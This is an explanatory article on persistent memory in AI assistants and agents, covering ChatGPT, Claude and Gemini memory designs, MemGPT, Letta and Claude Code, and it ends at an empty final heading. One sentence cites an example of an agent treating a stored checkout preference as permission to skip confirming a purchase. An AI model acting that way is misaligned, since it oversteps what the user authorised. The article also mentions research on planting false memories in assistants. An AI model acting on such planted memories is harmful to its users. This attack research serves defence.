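# Persistent memory in deployed AI assistants and agents

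## What does it mean for an AI assistant to remember?

Persistent memory is information that an AI assistant keeps outside the underlying model after a session ends and can use in later sessions. A session is one complete conversation or one complete run of an agent (a program in which a model works through a task by calling tools). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have persistent memory now, as do many agents that work on code or customer cases. An assistant with memory can act in June on something its user mentioned in March, which the language model inside it cannot do without a memory system.

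### Why a model starts every session blank

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets the weights, and companies freeze them once they deploy a frontier model, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from Transformer, considers this a good thing for now, because ill-meaning users could easily corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback.

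A model can draw only on its weights and its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* calls it a "working memory" for the model.

Even within one conversation, continuity comes from software outside the model. Software using Anthropic's standard interface to Claude must resend the entire conversation with each new message, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Developers can insert earlier replies that Claude never wrote, and the model has no separate record to check them against. A newer option, in beta as of November 2026, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

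Companies do replace a model's weights, sometimes quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor, describes collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from user interactions, turning users' reactions into a training signal, and shipping new weights as often as every five hours. This gives users a new version of the model, but not one that remembers what a particular user said earlier.

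### Three places to keep something

For an assistant to use in June what it heard in March, the information must be kept somewhere in the meantime. It could be kept in the model's weights, in a very long context window, or in an external store. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses the same division.

Writing new facts to a model's weights is hard. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen. When they had trained each fact by repeating the same statement, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. When they had used 24 varied examples per fact (rewordings, questions with answers, small scenarios),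 it answered 46% correctly. Putting the fact in the prompt instead of training on it gave 91%, but the grading was more lenient, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

The model also kept traces of the facts it had forgotten. Training on a fact raises the probability that the model assigns to a sentence stating it. For facts that were trained by repetition and on which the model now failed every question, a median of 69% of that rise (measured in log-probability) remained. So even when a fact in the weights is no longer useful to the user, it is hard to call it deleted. This was a small model, and frontier models may behave differently.

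Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who founded the startup Engram, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company the way an employee of several years does, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Quartz (2026) reported that Engram launched publicly in June 2026 with $98 million in funding and early partnerships with Microsoft, Notion and the legal AI startup Harvey.

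It may be easier to save every past conversation and paste them all into a long context window. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, which Anthropic, in *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, puts at about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. But Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect called context rot. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 435 works, cites the BEAM benchmark, on which even models with million-token windows did worse on very long conversation histories. It also cites work in which long context cost much more than retrieval (fetching only the relevant passages) but was generally more accurate, so a large window is still worth having.

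The context window is gone when the call to the model ends, so the March transcript has to be kept in a file or a database until June. "Long context" across sessions is therefore an external store from which the software fetches everything, every time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a larger window also doesn't, by itself, provide a way to delete things or control who has access to them. Compaction, in which the software replaces a nearly full conversation with a summary, lets a single conversation run longer but carries nothing into the next.

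That leaves the memory store, a database or set of files that software keeps between sessions. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates stores outside the model as the strongest option for tracing where a memory came from, setting permissions and logging deletions, and memory inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion. From here on, "persistent memory" means the external store.

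An assistant's memory is more than a store it can search. Many AI products search a handbook or the web and add what they find to the model's context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, but other people write and maintain those sources. A memory store is built from the assistant's own sessions, so the system has to decide what to keep, how to word it, when to update it, and what to do when two entries conflict.

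### Write, store, retrieve, use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a paper on planting false memories in assistants, put the whole process into two lines. The first covers the session in which the assistant saves something:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

M is the set of memories already in the store. U = (q, d) is the user's input, where q is the request and d is any material that comes with it, such as an attached document or a web page. W is the writer, which is whatever decides what to save. It takes the input and the existing memories and produces a set of new memories, which may be empty. M′ is the resulting store, the union (∪) of the old memories and the new ones.

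The second line covers a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input. R is retrieval, which takes U′ and the store M′ and returns the memories that go into the context window. G is the language model, and y is the response it generates. G receives only what R returns from M′, and its weights are the same as in the earlier session, so that session can affect y only through R.

Suppose the owner of a small firm attaches a supplier's invoice in March and asks the assistant to check the VAT, adding that invoices over 5,000 euros need a second signature. The attachment is d and the message is q. The store M already holds two entries: the user likes short replies, and in February the assistant prepared an invoice for 900 euros to a client called Hoekstra. W doesn't save the VAT question, which won't matter next week, but saves one sentence, "Invoices over 5,000 euros need a second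 signature." M′ has three entries. The new sentence stays in the store unchanged for three months. In June the user opens a new session and asks for an invoice to Hoekstra for 7,200 euros, without mentioning signatures. This is U′. R returns the rule, the software places it in the window along with the request, and G produces an invoice with two signature lines.

Systems implement W and R differently. In some, the model writes memories itself by calling a memory tool during the conversation. In others, a separate program such as Mem0 monitors the conversation and selects what to save. Retrieval can be trivial. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, Claude writes a note in Tuesday's conversation, and the software inserts it into Thursday's before the user's first message. That works while the notes are short. With thousands of entries, R has to be selective, and many systems select entries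 by similarity of meaning.

To do that, the software turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The two newer models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produce 1,536 and 3,072 numbers per text by default. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists pictured as arrows. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so the software can find the cosine by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products. For an example with invented values and only two numbers per text, suppose the June request is (0.8, 0.6), the signature rule (0.28, 0.96), the February invoice (0.6, 0.8) and the liking for short replies (−0.6, 0.8). The rule scores 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.80, the February invoice scores 0.96 and the short replies score 0. If R fetches the two best matches,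 the model receives the rule along with the invoice, but if R fetches only one, the model receives just the old invoice for 900 euros.

An old invoice resembles a request for an invoice more than a rule about signatures does, but the model needs the rule. Similarity also doesn't account for dates. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yadav in which standard retrieval over changing knowledge returned outdated facts 15 to 40% of the time.

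### Where the second signature goes missing

Mistakes with the invoice can come from W as well as from retrieval. W may save nothing, because the rule came as an aside in a message about VAT. Or it may save "invoices need a second signature" but omit the threshold, so the assistant will ask for two signatures even on a 40-euro bill.

Storage fails if a later clean-up merges the rule into a vaguer one, such as "the firm has approval rules for invoices". It also fails if the user raises the limit to 10,000 euros in May and both versions stay in the store. The formula, read literally, would keep both, because a union can only add entries. A working system also needs a way to revise and delete them.

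A model can fail to use a memory even when every earlier step has worked. For example, it may write an invoice with one signature line even though the rule against this is in its context window.

Most of these failures look the same to the user, who gets back an invoice with one signature line, but they need different repairs. Better search won't recover a sentence that W never saved, and a better writer won't help if the model doesn't use the memories it receives. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore measure writing, retrieval and use separately in their attack experiments. One of their reasons is that if a model seldom writes the memory in question, too few cases remain to judge the later steps.

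The losses also compound. If each of the four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the assistant would apply the rule to only about 66% of the invoices that need it.

### What there is to remember

The signature rule is one kind of thing an assistant might store. Ding and colleagues separate records of events, facts, preferences and procedures. They trace the distinction between memory for events and memory for facts to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who drew it in 1972.

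A record of an event might say that on 12 March the user attached a supplier's invoice and asked about VAT. The other kinds of memory are built from these records, which accumulate quickly and include private details that nobody meant to save. The software stores a fact without the occasion it came from, for example that the firm's threshold is 5,000 euros or that the client is called Hoekstra. The usual problem with facts is that they go out of date, and an assistant that perfectly recalls an outdated fact will be confidently wrong.

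The model weighs a fact as evidence, but it applies a preference, such as "Send invoices as PDFs", as a standing instruction. The risk is that the model will also apply the preference in situations it was never about. Ding and colleagues give the example of a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

A procedure is a stored way of doing something, such as preparing an invoice: fill in the template, check the client's VAT number, add a second signature line above 5,000 euros, and email the invoice to the bookkeeper. A mistake in a procedure can do more harm than one in other kinds of memory, because an agent may simply carry out the steps. If the firm changes bookkeepers, an outdated procedure sends the invoice to the old one.

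These kinds overlap in practice. The signature rule is a fact about the firm, but the assistant ought to follow it like an instruction, and it could also be a step in the invoicing procedure. The store often holds all of them as pieces of text distinguished only by a label, and Ding and colleagues point out that nothing in an LLM agent stops a procedural lesson from silently overwriting a fact. Condensing an event into a fact also tends to lose its source. In June, the store may still hold the 5,000-euro rule but no longer show who stated it or when, which people will want to know if a colleague disputes it.

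## How does memory work in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini?

Whether an assistant still has the second-signature rule in June depends on which assistant the firm's owner uses and which version of its memory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made large changes to memory during 2026. The three products differ most in what prompts W, the writer, to save something and whether it works during the conversation or afterwards. Unless another date is given, this section describes the products as of November 2026.

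### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's first memory system was a list of short statements called saved memories. OpenAI began testing it with a small share of users in February 2024, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), and by September offered it on the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember something, or ChatGPT could save a detail without being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for a birthday card.

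OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the present system, explains why the list wasn't enough. ChatGPT wrote to it only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI likens this to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also went out of date. A user who had once wanted dinner in Singapore could ask for takeout that was still open after returning home to California, and get suggestions for all-night places in Singapore.

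This system could easily have missed the signature rule, which the owner never told the assistant to remember.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, its name for background consolidation, which merges, corrects and rewrites the assistant's memories between sessions. It appeared in settings as a second switch, "Reference chat history", next to the one for saved memories. Plus and Pro subscribers got it first, and free users got a lighter version with only short-term continuity in June 2025. OpenAI says the first version was never sufficient by itself, and its *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advised people to use saved memories for anything they wanted ChatGPT to always keep in mind.

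The software developer Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that ChatGPT automatically put details of earlier conversations at the start of every new one. He disliked this because it made it harder to know what was in the model's context and how it might affect the answer.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's current memory system on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). According to OpenAI's comparison of the three generations, the 2025 system used both saved memories and dreaming, while the 2026 system uses only dreaming.

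The formula from the previous section, M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), fits the 2024 list fairly well, since each conversation could add entries and the old ones mostly stayed. Dreaming is closer to this:

M′ = D(M, H)

H is the history of past chats, and D is the background process that produces a new version of the whole memory, so an entry can change without a new message from the user. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. D can replace an outdated signature limit, but each run could also make the rule less precise. In OpenAI's own tests, the new system did better than the older ones at recalling facts, following preferences and staying current.

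Running dreaming for everyone takes a lot of compute. A saved memory uses almost none until a model reads it, whereas dreaming is a background process that has to work through the chats of people who may not come back for weeks. OpenAI says that recent improvements cut the compute needed to serve dreaming to free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the new system. The savings also let the company raise memory capacity for Plus and Pro users. The fivefold reduction doesn't show how much compute dreaming uses per person, but even a small amount adds up across ChatGPT's user base. *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a report by the Austrian news outlet Kosmo, cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026. According to Kosmo, the rollout started with Plus and Pro users in the United States and later reached more countries and plans.

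ChatGPT shows users a high-level memory summary, which a model writes from past sessions. ChatGPT can also use details that don't appear in the summary, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Depending on plan and region, memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT no longer needs to consult all of these for every reply. It looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the answer, and it may also include a remembered detail in a web search, such as a dietary preference when the user is looking for a restaurant.

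Some users miss the list. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes having used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. The complaint is reasonable, because the old list often missed things but kept what users added roughly as they had worded it, and a summary that a model keeps rewriting may not. Someone who needs the 5,000-euro threshold kept word for word might well prefer the 2024 design. OpenAI lets users switch back to it where the option is available.

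Memory in ChatGPT is on by default, and users can opt out. The main exceptions are ChatGPT for Healthcare and Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, where the improved memory is off until an administrator makes it available. When OpenAI added chat history in 2025, the feature was off by default for people who had already turned memory off. A temporary chat can use existing memories if the user chooses this at the start, but it never creates or updates any.

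### Claude

Anthropic first wrote memories in a background process and later moved to writing them during the chat, nearly the reverse of OpenAI's path. The first version reached the Team and Enterprise plans in September 2025 and the Pro and Max plans that October, according to Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams*. A small number of organizations still use this version, so Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still describes it. The software condenses the user's conversations into a single summary, updates it every 24 hours, and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project.

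A daily update can be too slow. If a user mentioned at ten in the morning that a deadline had moved, Claude could still be using the old date in a new chat at noon. The user could avoid the delay by telling Claude to change the summary, but had to remember to do so.

On 25 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* a system in which Claude saves memories during a conversation as short files, each on one topic. Claude saves things when the user says "remember this" but also unprompted, and the memories are available from the start of the next conversation. Claude can save the signature rule immediately if it judges the remark worth keeping.

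Each company has fixed the weakness of its own earlier design. OpenAI's earlier system saved memories during the chat but missed details that nobody flagged, while Anthropic's captured more but could take up to a day to do so. Anthropic now relies on the model to identify what to save without a cue, but it may no longer revise memories on a schedule. Anthropic doesn't describe any background pass over the topics in the Claude app, so an entry about a July trip could still list it as upcoming in August, until a conversation touches on it again. Deleting a chat also used to remove its contents from the summary at the next update, whereas a topic file remains after the chat it came from is deleted.

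Claude's memory writer also has a filter, which by default excludes topics such as health, religion, politics and ethnicity. Users can lift this restriction if, for instance, they want every recipe to account for a gluten allergy. Claude doesn't save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status even if the user asks. OpenAI is less restrictive. In 2024 it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unprompted, and it now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

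On paid plans, Claude can also search the user's old chats, without relying on the memory writer, when the user asks something like "What did we discuss about the invoices?" The search appears in the conversation as a tool call, and Claude cites the chats it used. Willison, looking at the 2025 version, preferred this to ChatGPT's approach because users could see exactly when Claude consulted earlier chats and what it fetched. That version also had a tool that listed recent chats by date.

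In the invoice example, search can partly make up for a missing memory. If Claude never saved the signature rule, the March conversation still contains it, and a June question about approval rules should find it. But the owner's actual request in June doesn't mention signatures, so Claude has little reason to search unless the owner remembers that there is a rule to look for. Free users can't search past conversations, though they do have the topics.

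#### Projects

A project is a workspace that groups chats and files on one subject. When Anthropic launched memory, it gave each project its own memory so that product launch plans would stay separate from client work, and confidential discussions separate from everything else. Anthropic called these boundaries a safety guardrail. They also help keep chatbots from seeming overfamiliar, which Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* reports can happen when people mix work and personal chats.

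According to the version of Anthropic's help page from 31 August 2026, each Claude project still had a separate memory space. By late November, Claude used a project's memory together with the user's general memory, and it could refer to what it had learned in a project in chats outside it. To keep a project fully separate, the user now has to turn off "Use account memory" for that project. Anyone who set up a project in 2025 expecting its contents to stay inside may want to check that setting.

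Claude still doesn't use one project's memory in another, but information may pass between them indirectly. A chat outside both projects can use something from the first, and if Claude saves a remark from that chat to the general memory, the second project can use it. This is an inference from Anthropic's published rules, and the company may well have safeguards against it.

ChatGPT offers a stricter option, Project-only memory. Chats in such a project can refer to one another but not to anything outside it, and chats outside can't refer to them.

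#### Cowork and work accounts

Since August 2026, Claude has shared its memory with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. If a user explains in chat who their manager is and how she likes her updates, Cowork can draft the next update without being told again, and what comes up during that task is available in chat afterwards. Cowork uses memory only in sessions that run in the cloud, not in those that run on the user's own computer.

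Memory is on by default for the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. In August, memory on Team and Enterprise accounts was off until each member turned it on. That changed in the autumn for most organizations created on or after 31 October 2026, where memory now starts on unless the member had already turned it off with the same account. In older organizations, it is still off until the member turns it on. An organization that upgrades from another plan keeps its original creation date. Memory is not on by default in organizations set up for US health-privacy law, on Claude's government platforms, or in Claude for Teachers. The owners of any organization can make memory unavailable to everyone in it.

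### Gemini

Gemini's memory has three parts, which Google built at different times. The simplest resembles ChatGPT's original list. A user could type a statement into Gemini's settings or ask Gemini to remember it during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car". By early 2026 the settings had a field called "Instructions for Gemini", which seems to serve much the same purpose.

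The second part of Gemini's memory draws on past chats. In early 2025, Google let subscribers to Gemini Advanced, its paid plan at the time, have Gemini use relevant earlier conversations in its answers, at first only in English. That August, Gemini began picking up details and preferences from conversations automatically. The setting was on by default, according to Engadget's *Gemini will remember more (or less) of what you say*, and came first to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in selected countries. In February 2026, Google started extending past chats to free users everywhere except Europe, 9to5Google (2026) reported. A month later, Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that the company was renaming the feature "memory". Memory reached Gemini's spoken conversations in June 2026, in English in the United States, according to 9to5Google.

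Gemini builds a profile of the user from these chats. To do so, it needs a separate setting called Keep Activity, which lets Google keep the chats and is on by default for adults with personal accounts. With Keep Activity off, chats disappear after 72 hours, leaving nothing to build a profile from, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. In November 2026 Google began showing users the profile as an editable memory summary, sorted into categories such as work, relationships and interests, with a history of changes. The summary is officially for adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the United States.

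Personal Intelligence, the third part, connects Gemini to the user's other Google services, including Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. It launched in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. Android Authority (2026) reported that Gemini loads only what seems most relevant to the request into the context window, not a whole mailbox. The user has to opt in and choose which apps to connect, but after that Personal Intelligence is on for every new chat unless the user switches it off.

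This is memory in a looser sense than in the previous section, because no writer chose what to save. Gemini could find a supplier's invoice that arrived by email in March even if the firm's owner had never mentioned it to an assistant. The drawback is that the mailbox also holds a great deal that nobody meant as an instruction or even as a lasting fact. The connected data can also become memory in the ordinary sense. If Gemini repeats something from an email in a chat, the chat then contains it too, and Google warns that Gemini might still use the information from there after the user disconnects Gmail.

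ChatGPT uses connected apps in a similar way, but Google has an advantage because it already holds years of many people's email, photos and searches.

The firm in the invoice example might not be able to use Google's *Personal Intelligence*, which, as of July 2026, excludes business, enterprise and education accounts on Workspace, Google's office suite. It also excludes anyone under 18 and users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Google still excluded the same regions and Workspace accounts in late October, when it brought Personal Intelligence to cars, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos*.

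Memory from past chats is available more widely. It came to the United Kingdom at the end of April 2026, on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, so Gemini can remember a British user's past chats without having access to their inbox. It appears to have reached the European Economic Area that spring too, without access to Gmail, Photos or Search history, but the evidence is only a summary by the news aggregator Particle News.

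### The three designs side by side

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a write | A background process that goes through past chats; requests to remember | Claude's judgement during the chat; requests to remember | Personal details and preferences that come up in chats; instructions the user enters |
| Form | A continually updated summary, or the older list of saved memories | Short files by topic, with further memory for each project | A profile in categories; connected apps remain separate sources |
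| Revision | In the background, including as dates pass | During later chats, or by the user | By the user; timing of automatic revision unclear |
| Route into a new chat | ChatGPT looks for context when it is likely to help | Memory is there from the start; paid plans can also search old chats | Gemini judges whether instructions, past chats or connected apps would help |
| Default | On, except in healthcare and regulated workspaces | On for individual plans; for Team and Enterprise, depends mainly on when the organization began | Memory on where available; Personal Intelligence opt-in |

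### Moving memories from one assistant to another

A year of accumulated memory gives users a reason to stay with an assistant, and companies want to make it easier for their rivals' customers to switch. Anthropic offered memory import and export when it launched memory in 2025, and still describes the feature as experimental on its help page. Google added import tools to Gemini in March 2026.

The three companies' memory stores have different structures, so users usually transfer memories between them as plain text. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini supplies a prompt for the user to paste into another assistant, such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT replies with a description of the information it has about the user. The user pastes this reply into Gemini, which opens a new chat containing it and uses it in later conversations.

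This takes a couple of minutes, but the second assistant receives only the first one's account of its memory, which it then interprets. Anything the first assistant leaves out of its reply is lost, and ChatGPT's summary is known to be incomplete. The signature rule might arrive without its threshold, or without its date and source conversation.

Importing the chats avoids some of this. Users can export their chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Gemini as ZIP files of up to 5 GB each, with at most five files a day. The process can take up to a day. Afterwards the user can search the old conversations in Gemini and continue them there, so the exact wording of the March message is still available. However, Google receives the full text of the imported conversations and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. Someone who only wants Gemini to know about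 the invoices would do better to paste in a paragraph, which shares much less.

At launch, Google did not offer these tools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to business, enterprise or under-18 accounts. It released them in the United Kingdom in late April, together with memory. Particle News reports that they came to the European Economic Area too.

Anthropic used the same copy-and-paste method when it moved Claude users from the daily summary to topics in the summer of 2026, because some memories could be lost in the move. Users had until 9 September to export the old summary, and Anthropic told them to paste it back into Claude and highlight anything Claude seemed to have forgotten.

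## How do agents manage their own memory?

Some agents had already been writing their own memory for almost three years when Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary with notes that Claude writes during the chat. The idea goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that gave a language model functions for moving text into and out of its own context window. In terms of the earlier formula, the model G also became the writer W and ran much of the retrieval R.

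### MemGPT

MemGPT's design borrows from operating systems. A computer has a small amount of fast memory and a large, slow disk. With virtual memory, the operating system makes the fast memory seem much larger to a program by moving data to disk when the program isn't using it and back when it's needed. In MemGPT, the context window acts as the fast memory and a database acts as the disk. Context windows were small at the time. The standard version of GPT-4 took about 8,000 tokens, or about 140 chat messages by the paper's estimate.

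MemGPT's context window always has three parts. The system instructions, which the model can't change, explain the memory system and its functions. The working context is a fixed-size block of text for key facts about the user and the character the agent plays. The model can edit it only by calling a function. The third part is a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of the older ones that no longer fit.

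Two databases store information outside the context window. Recall storage contains the entire message history, which the software saves automatically. Archival storage contains longer texts, such as documents, that the model or a developer chooses to add. The model can search both.

When a user sends a message, the software adds it to the queue, saves a copy in recall storage and runs the model on everything in the window. The model responds with a function call, for example to edit the working context or search the archive. The software checks the call, carries it out and adds the result or an error message to the queue. The model can trigger another run immediately, so it can do several searches before replying. Timers can also start the model without a user message.

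The software warns the model before the window overflows. In the paper's example settings, the warning comes when the window is 70% full, or about 5,700 tokens for GPT-4. The model can then copy anything important to the working context or the archive. At 100%, the software removes half a window's worth of messages (around 80 of average length) and has a model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The originals stay in recall storage.

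A language model has to start a search of its archived memory itself, whereas an operating system detects when an ordinary program needs data that is on disk and fetches it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* uses the term "memory blindness" for the case where an agent has archived an important fact and can no longer tell that it exists.

### The original tests

Packer and colleagues first tested recall in conversation, using transcripts of two people chatting over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. They had a model write questions that only someone who had taken part could answer. MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1% to 92.5%, GPT-4 Turbo's from 35.3% to 93.4%, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 38.7% to 66.9%.

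The comparison favored MemGPT. The models without it got only a lossy summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. At the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's context window. So the test shows that searching a transcript beats relying on a summary of it, but not whether searching beats reading the whole transcript.

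A lookup task is better evidence that the model could manage several steps by itself. The researchers made 140 pairs of random identifiers, in which looking up one could return another that the model also had to look up. The list was about as long as GPT-4's context window. GPT-4 alone dropped to 0% accuracy by three levels of nesting, while GPT-4 with MemGPT was unaffected even at four. GPT-4 Turbo with MemGPT got worse from two levels on because it didn't do enough lookups.

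When MemGPT answered 50 questions from a Wikipedia archive, it also often stopped searching too early. In principle, it could have kept paging through the results until it found the right article.

These results are mainly of historical interest. Agents with million-token context windows fill them far less often. Later systems have kept more of MemGPT's central idea, that a model can edit its own memory, than of its queue management.

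### Letta's memory blocks

MemGPT became part of Letta, a company that grew out of the research, in September 2024. Letta divided the working context into memory blocks. In May 2025, it described a block as a piece of text with a label, a size limit and, optionally, a description of its purpose. The "human" block, for what the agent learns about the user, and the "persona" block, for the agent's own character, both come from MemGPT's chat agent. If the agent says it prefers vanilla ice cream, it can record this in the persona block and give the same answer a month later.

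According to Letta's *Agent Memory & Architecture*, which describes the system of late 2025, an agent could insert text in a block, replace a passage or rewrite the whole block, and it still had MemGPT's recall and archival storage. Letta saves blocks in a database and builds the context window from their current versions, so an edit from one session is already in the window when the next one starts. Developers can make a block read-only, which is useful for company policies. At first they also had to choose the agent's set of blocks, but in September 2025 Letta adopted Anthropic's memory tool, which lets an agent change that set itself.

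A memory block has limited space, so an agent that keeps learning eventually has to shorten or drop something. Doing this during a task takes time and tokens. But agents can share blocks, so a second agent can tidy the first one's memory while the first is idle.

### Thinking while the user is away

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, worked out this idea at Letta and Berkeley. Normally a model receives the background c and the question q together and spends some budget of tokens, B, on the answer. In their method, the model first sees only c and rewrites it as c′, adding conclusions that might be useful later. When q arrives, the model answers from c′ with a smaller budget, b:

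S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

S is the preparation, T_b is the work done within budget b once the question is known, and a is the answer.

To test this, they split maths problems into a setup and a question, and gave the model the setup first. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of n, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. From this alone, a model can work out that the player to move loses if n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. It then gets the question, which is how many values of n up to 2024 let Bob force a win. If it has already worked out the rule, it only has to count those values, and there are 809.

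The models needed about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on school-level problems and 18% on competition problems. When ten questions shared the same background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. This figure assumes that a token costs ten times as much when a user is waiting for it, so a developer who pays the same price for all tokens would save less.

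Preparation didn't always help. When the GPT-4o models had plenty of tokens at question time, they did slightly better on the school-level problems without it, perhaps because the extra conclusions were distracting. OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the background. In a coding test, preparation reduced token use by up to about a third at low token budgets, but the agent did better without it at high ones. The test measured only whether the agent changed the same files as the human programmers, not whether its code worked.

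This is decent evidence that thinking about a text in advance helps. It is weaker evidence about memory, since each background in the maths tests was complete and correct, whereas a memory store has gaps and keeps changing for months. The rewriting prompt could cause problems there, because the agent is told to write inferences and hypotheses as well as facts and, when uncertain, to replace old facts with the most likely new ones. An agent that reads the block a week later may be unable to tell which sentences came from the user and which were guesses.

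### Memory as files in Git

In February 2026, Letta moved its coding agent's memory into ordinary files tracked with Git, the program most software developers use to record changes to their code. An agent that can search, edit and write scripts for a codebase can use the same skills on its own memory.

Git also lets several agents work on the same memory at once. Previously, a single background agent had to process old sessions one at a time, because nothing coordinated simultaneous edits. Now each subagent (an agent that another agent starts for part of a job) can edit a separate working copy, and Git merges the results. A new Letta agent can use this to read a user's old Claude Code and Codex sessions in parallel. Git detects when two subagents change the same line in different ways, but not when statements in different files contradict each other, such as that the tests need a database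 and that they don't.

A month later, Letta announced that it would replace its older functions for editing memory in a database, and the sleep-time agents that ran on its servers, with file operations and subagents on the client side. So the company has dropped much of MemGPT's mechanism, though its agents still keep some text in the context window at all times and have to fetch the rest.

As of December 2026, according to Letta's *MemFS*, the software puts files from the top level of the memory folder into the system prompt on every turn. Files in subfolders stay out until the agent opens them, but an index called MEMORY.md shows which files are there. The software doesn't search by embeddings by default, so the agent relies on file names and keyword search. The index partly remedies memory blindness, because the agent can at least see that a file about builds, for example, exists. A vague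 file name would undo much of that benefit.

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Letta calls its background memory consolidation "dreaming". According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, subagents review recent conversations after a set number of steps, or when the software compacts the context window. If users turn on "Agent reviews before applying", the agent itself does the review in a second background conversation, without asking the user for approval. Letta also offers a larger clean-up that backs up the memory, merges duplicates and splits long files. In the February version, the goal was 15 to 25 focused files.

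### Claude Code and the memory tool

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar design. The user can write standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Claude keeps its own notes in a separate folder. Anthropic calls this note-taking feature auto memory, and it is on by default. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four kinds of notes: facts about the user, the user's feedback, facts about the project that aren't in the code, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker.

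Each memory has its own file and one line in an index called MEMORY.md. At the start of a session, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens the other files when it needs them. If Claude lets the index grow past the limit, the software still saves it but returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it. The software would not load anything past the limit at the start of the next session.

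Developers who build their own agents can use a more basic version. The memory tool, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, lets Claude view, create, rename and delete files, and replace text or insert lines in them. Claude requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out on whatever storage the developer has chosen. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help with a support ticket, and Claude lists the memory folder, reads a file of customer service guidelines it finds there, and then drafts the reply.

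Whenever Claude's memory tool is on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to check the memory folder before doing anything else. The instruction also includes a warning that the context window could be reset at any moment, so that Claude writes down its progress. For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a list of features, and that later sessions start by reading them. It also recommends that Claude mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, since the next session might otherwise build on a feature that doesn't work.

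### Stores and dreams in Claude Managed Agents

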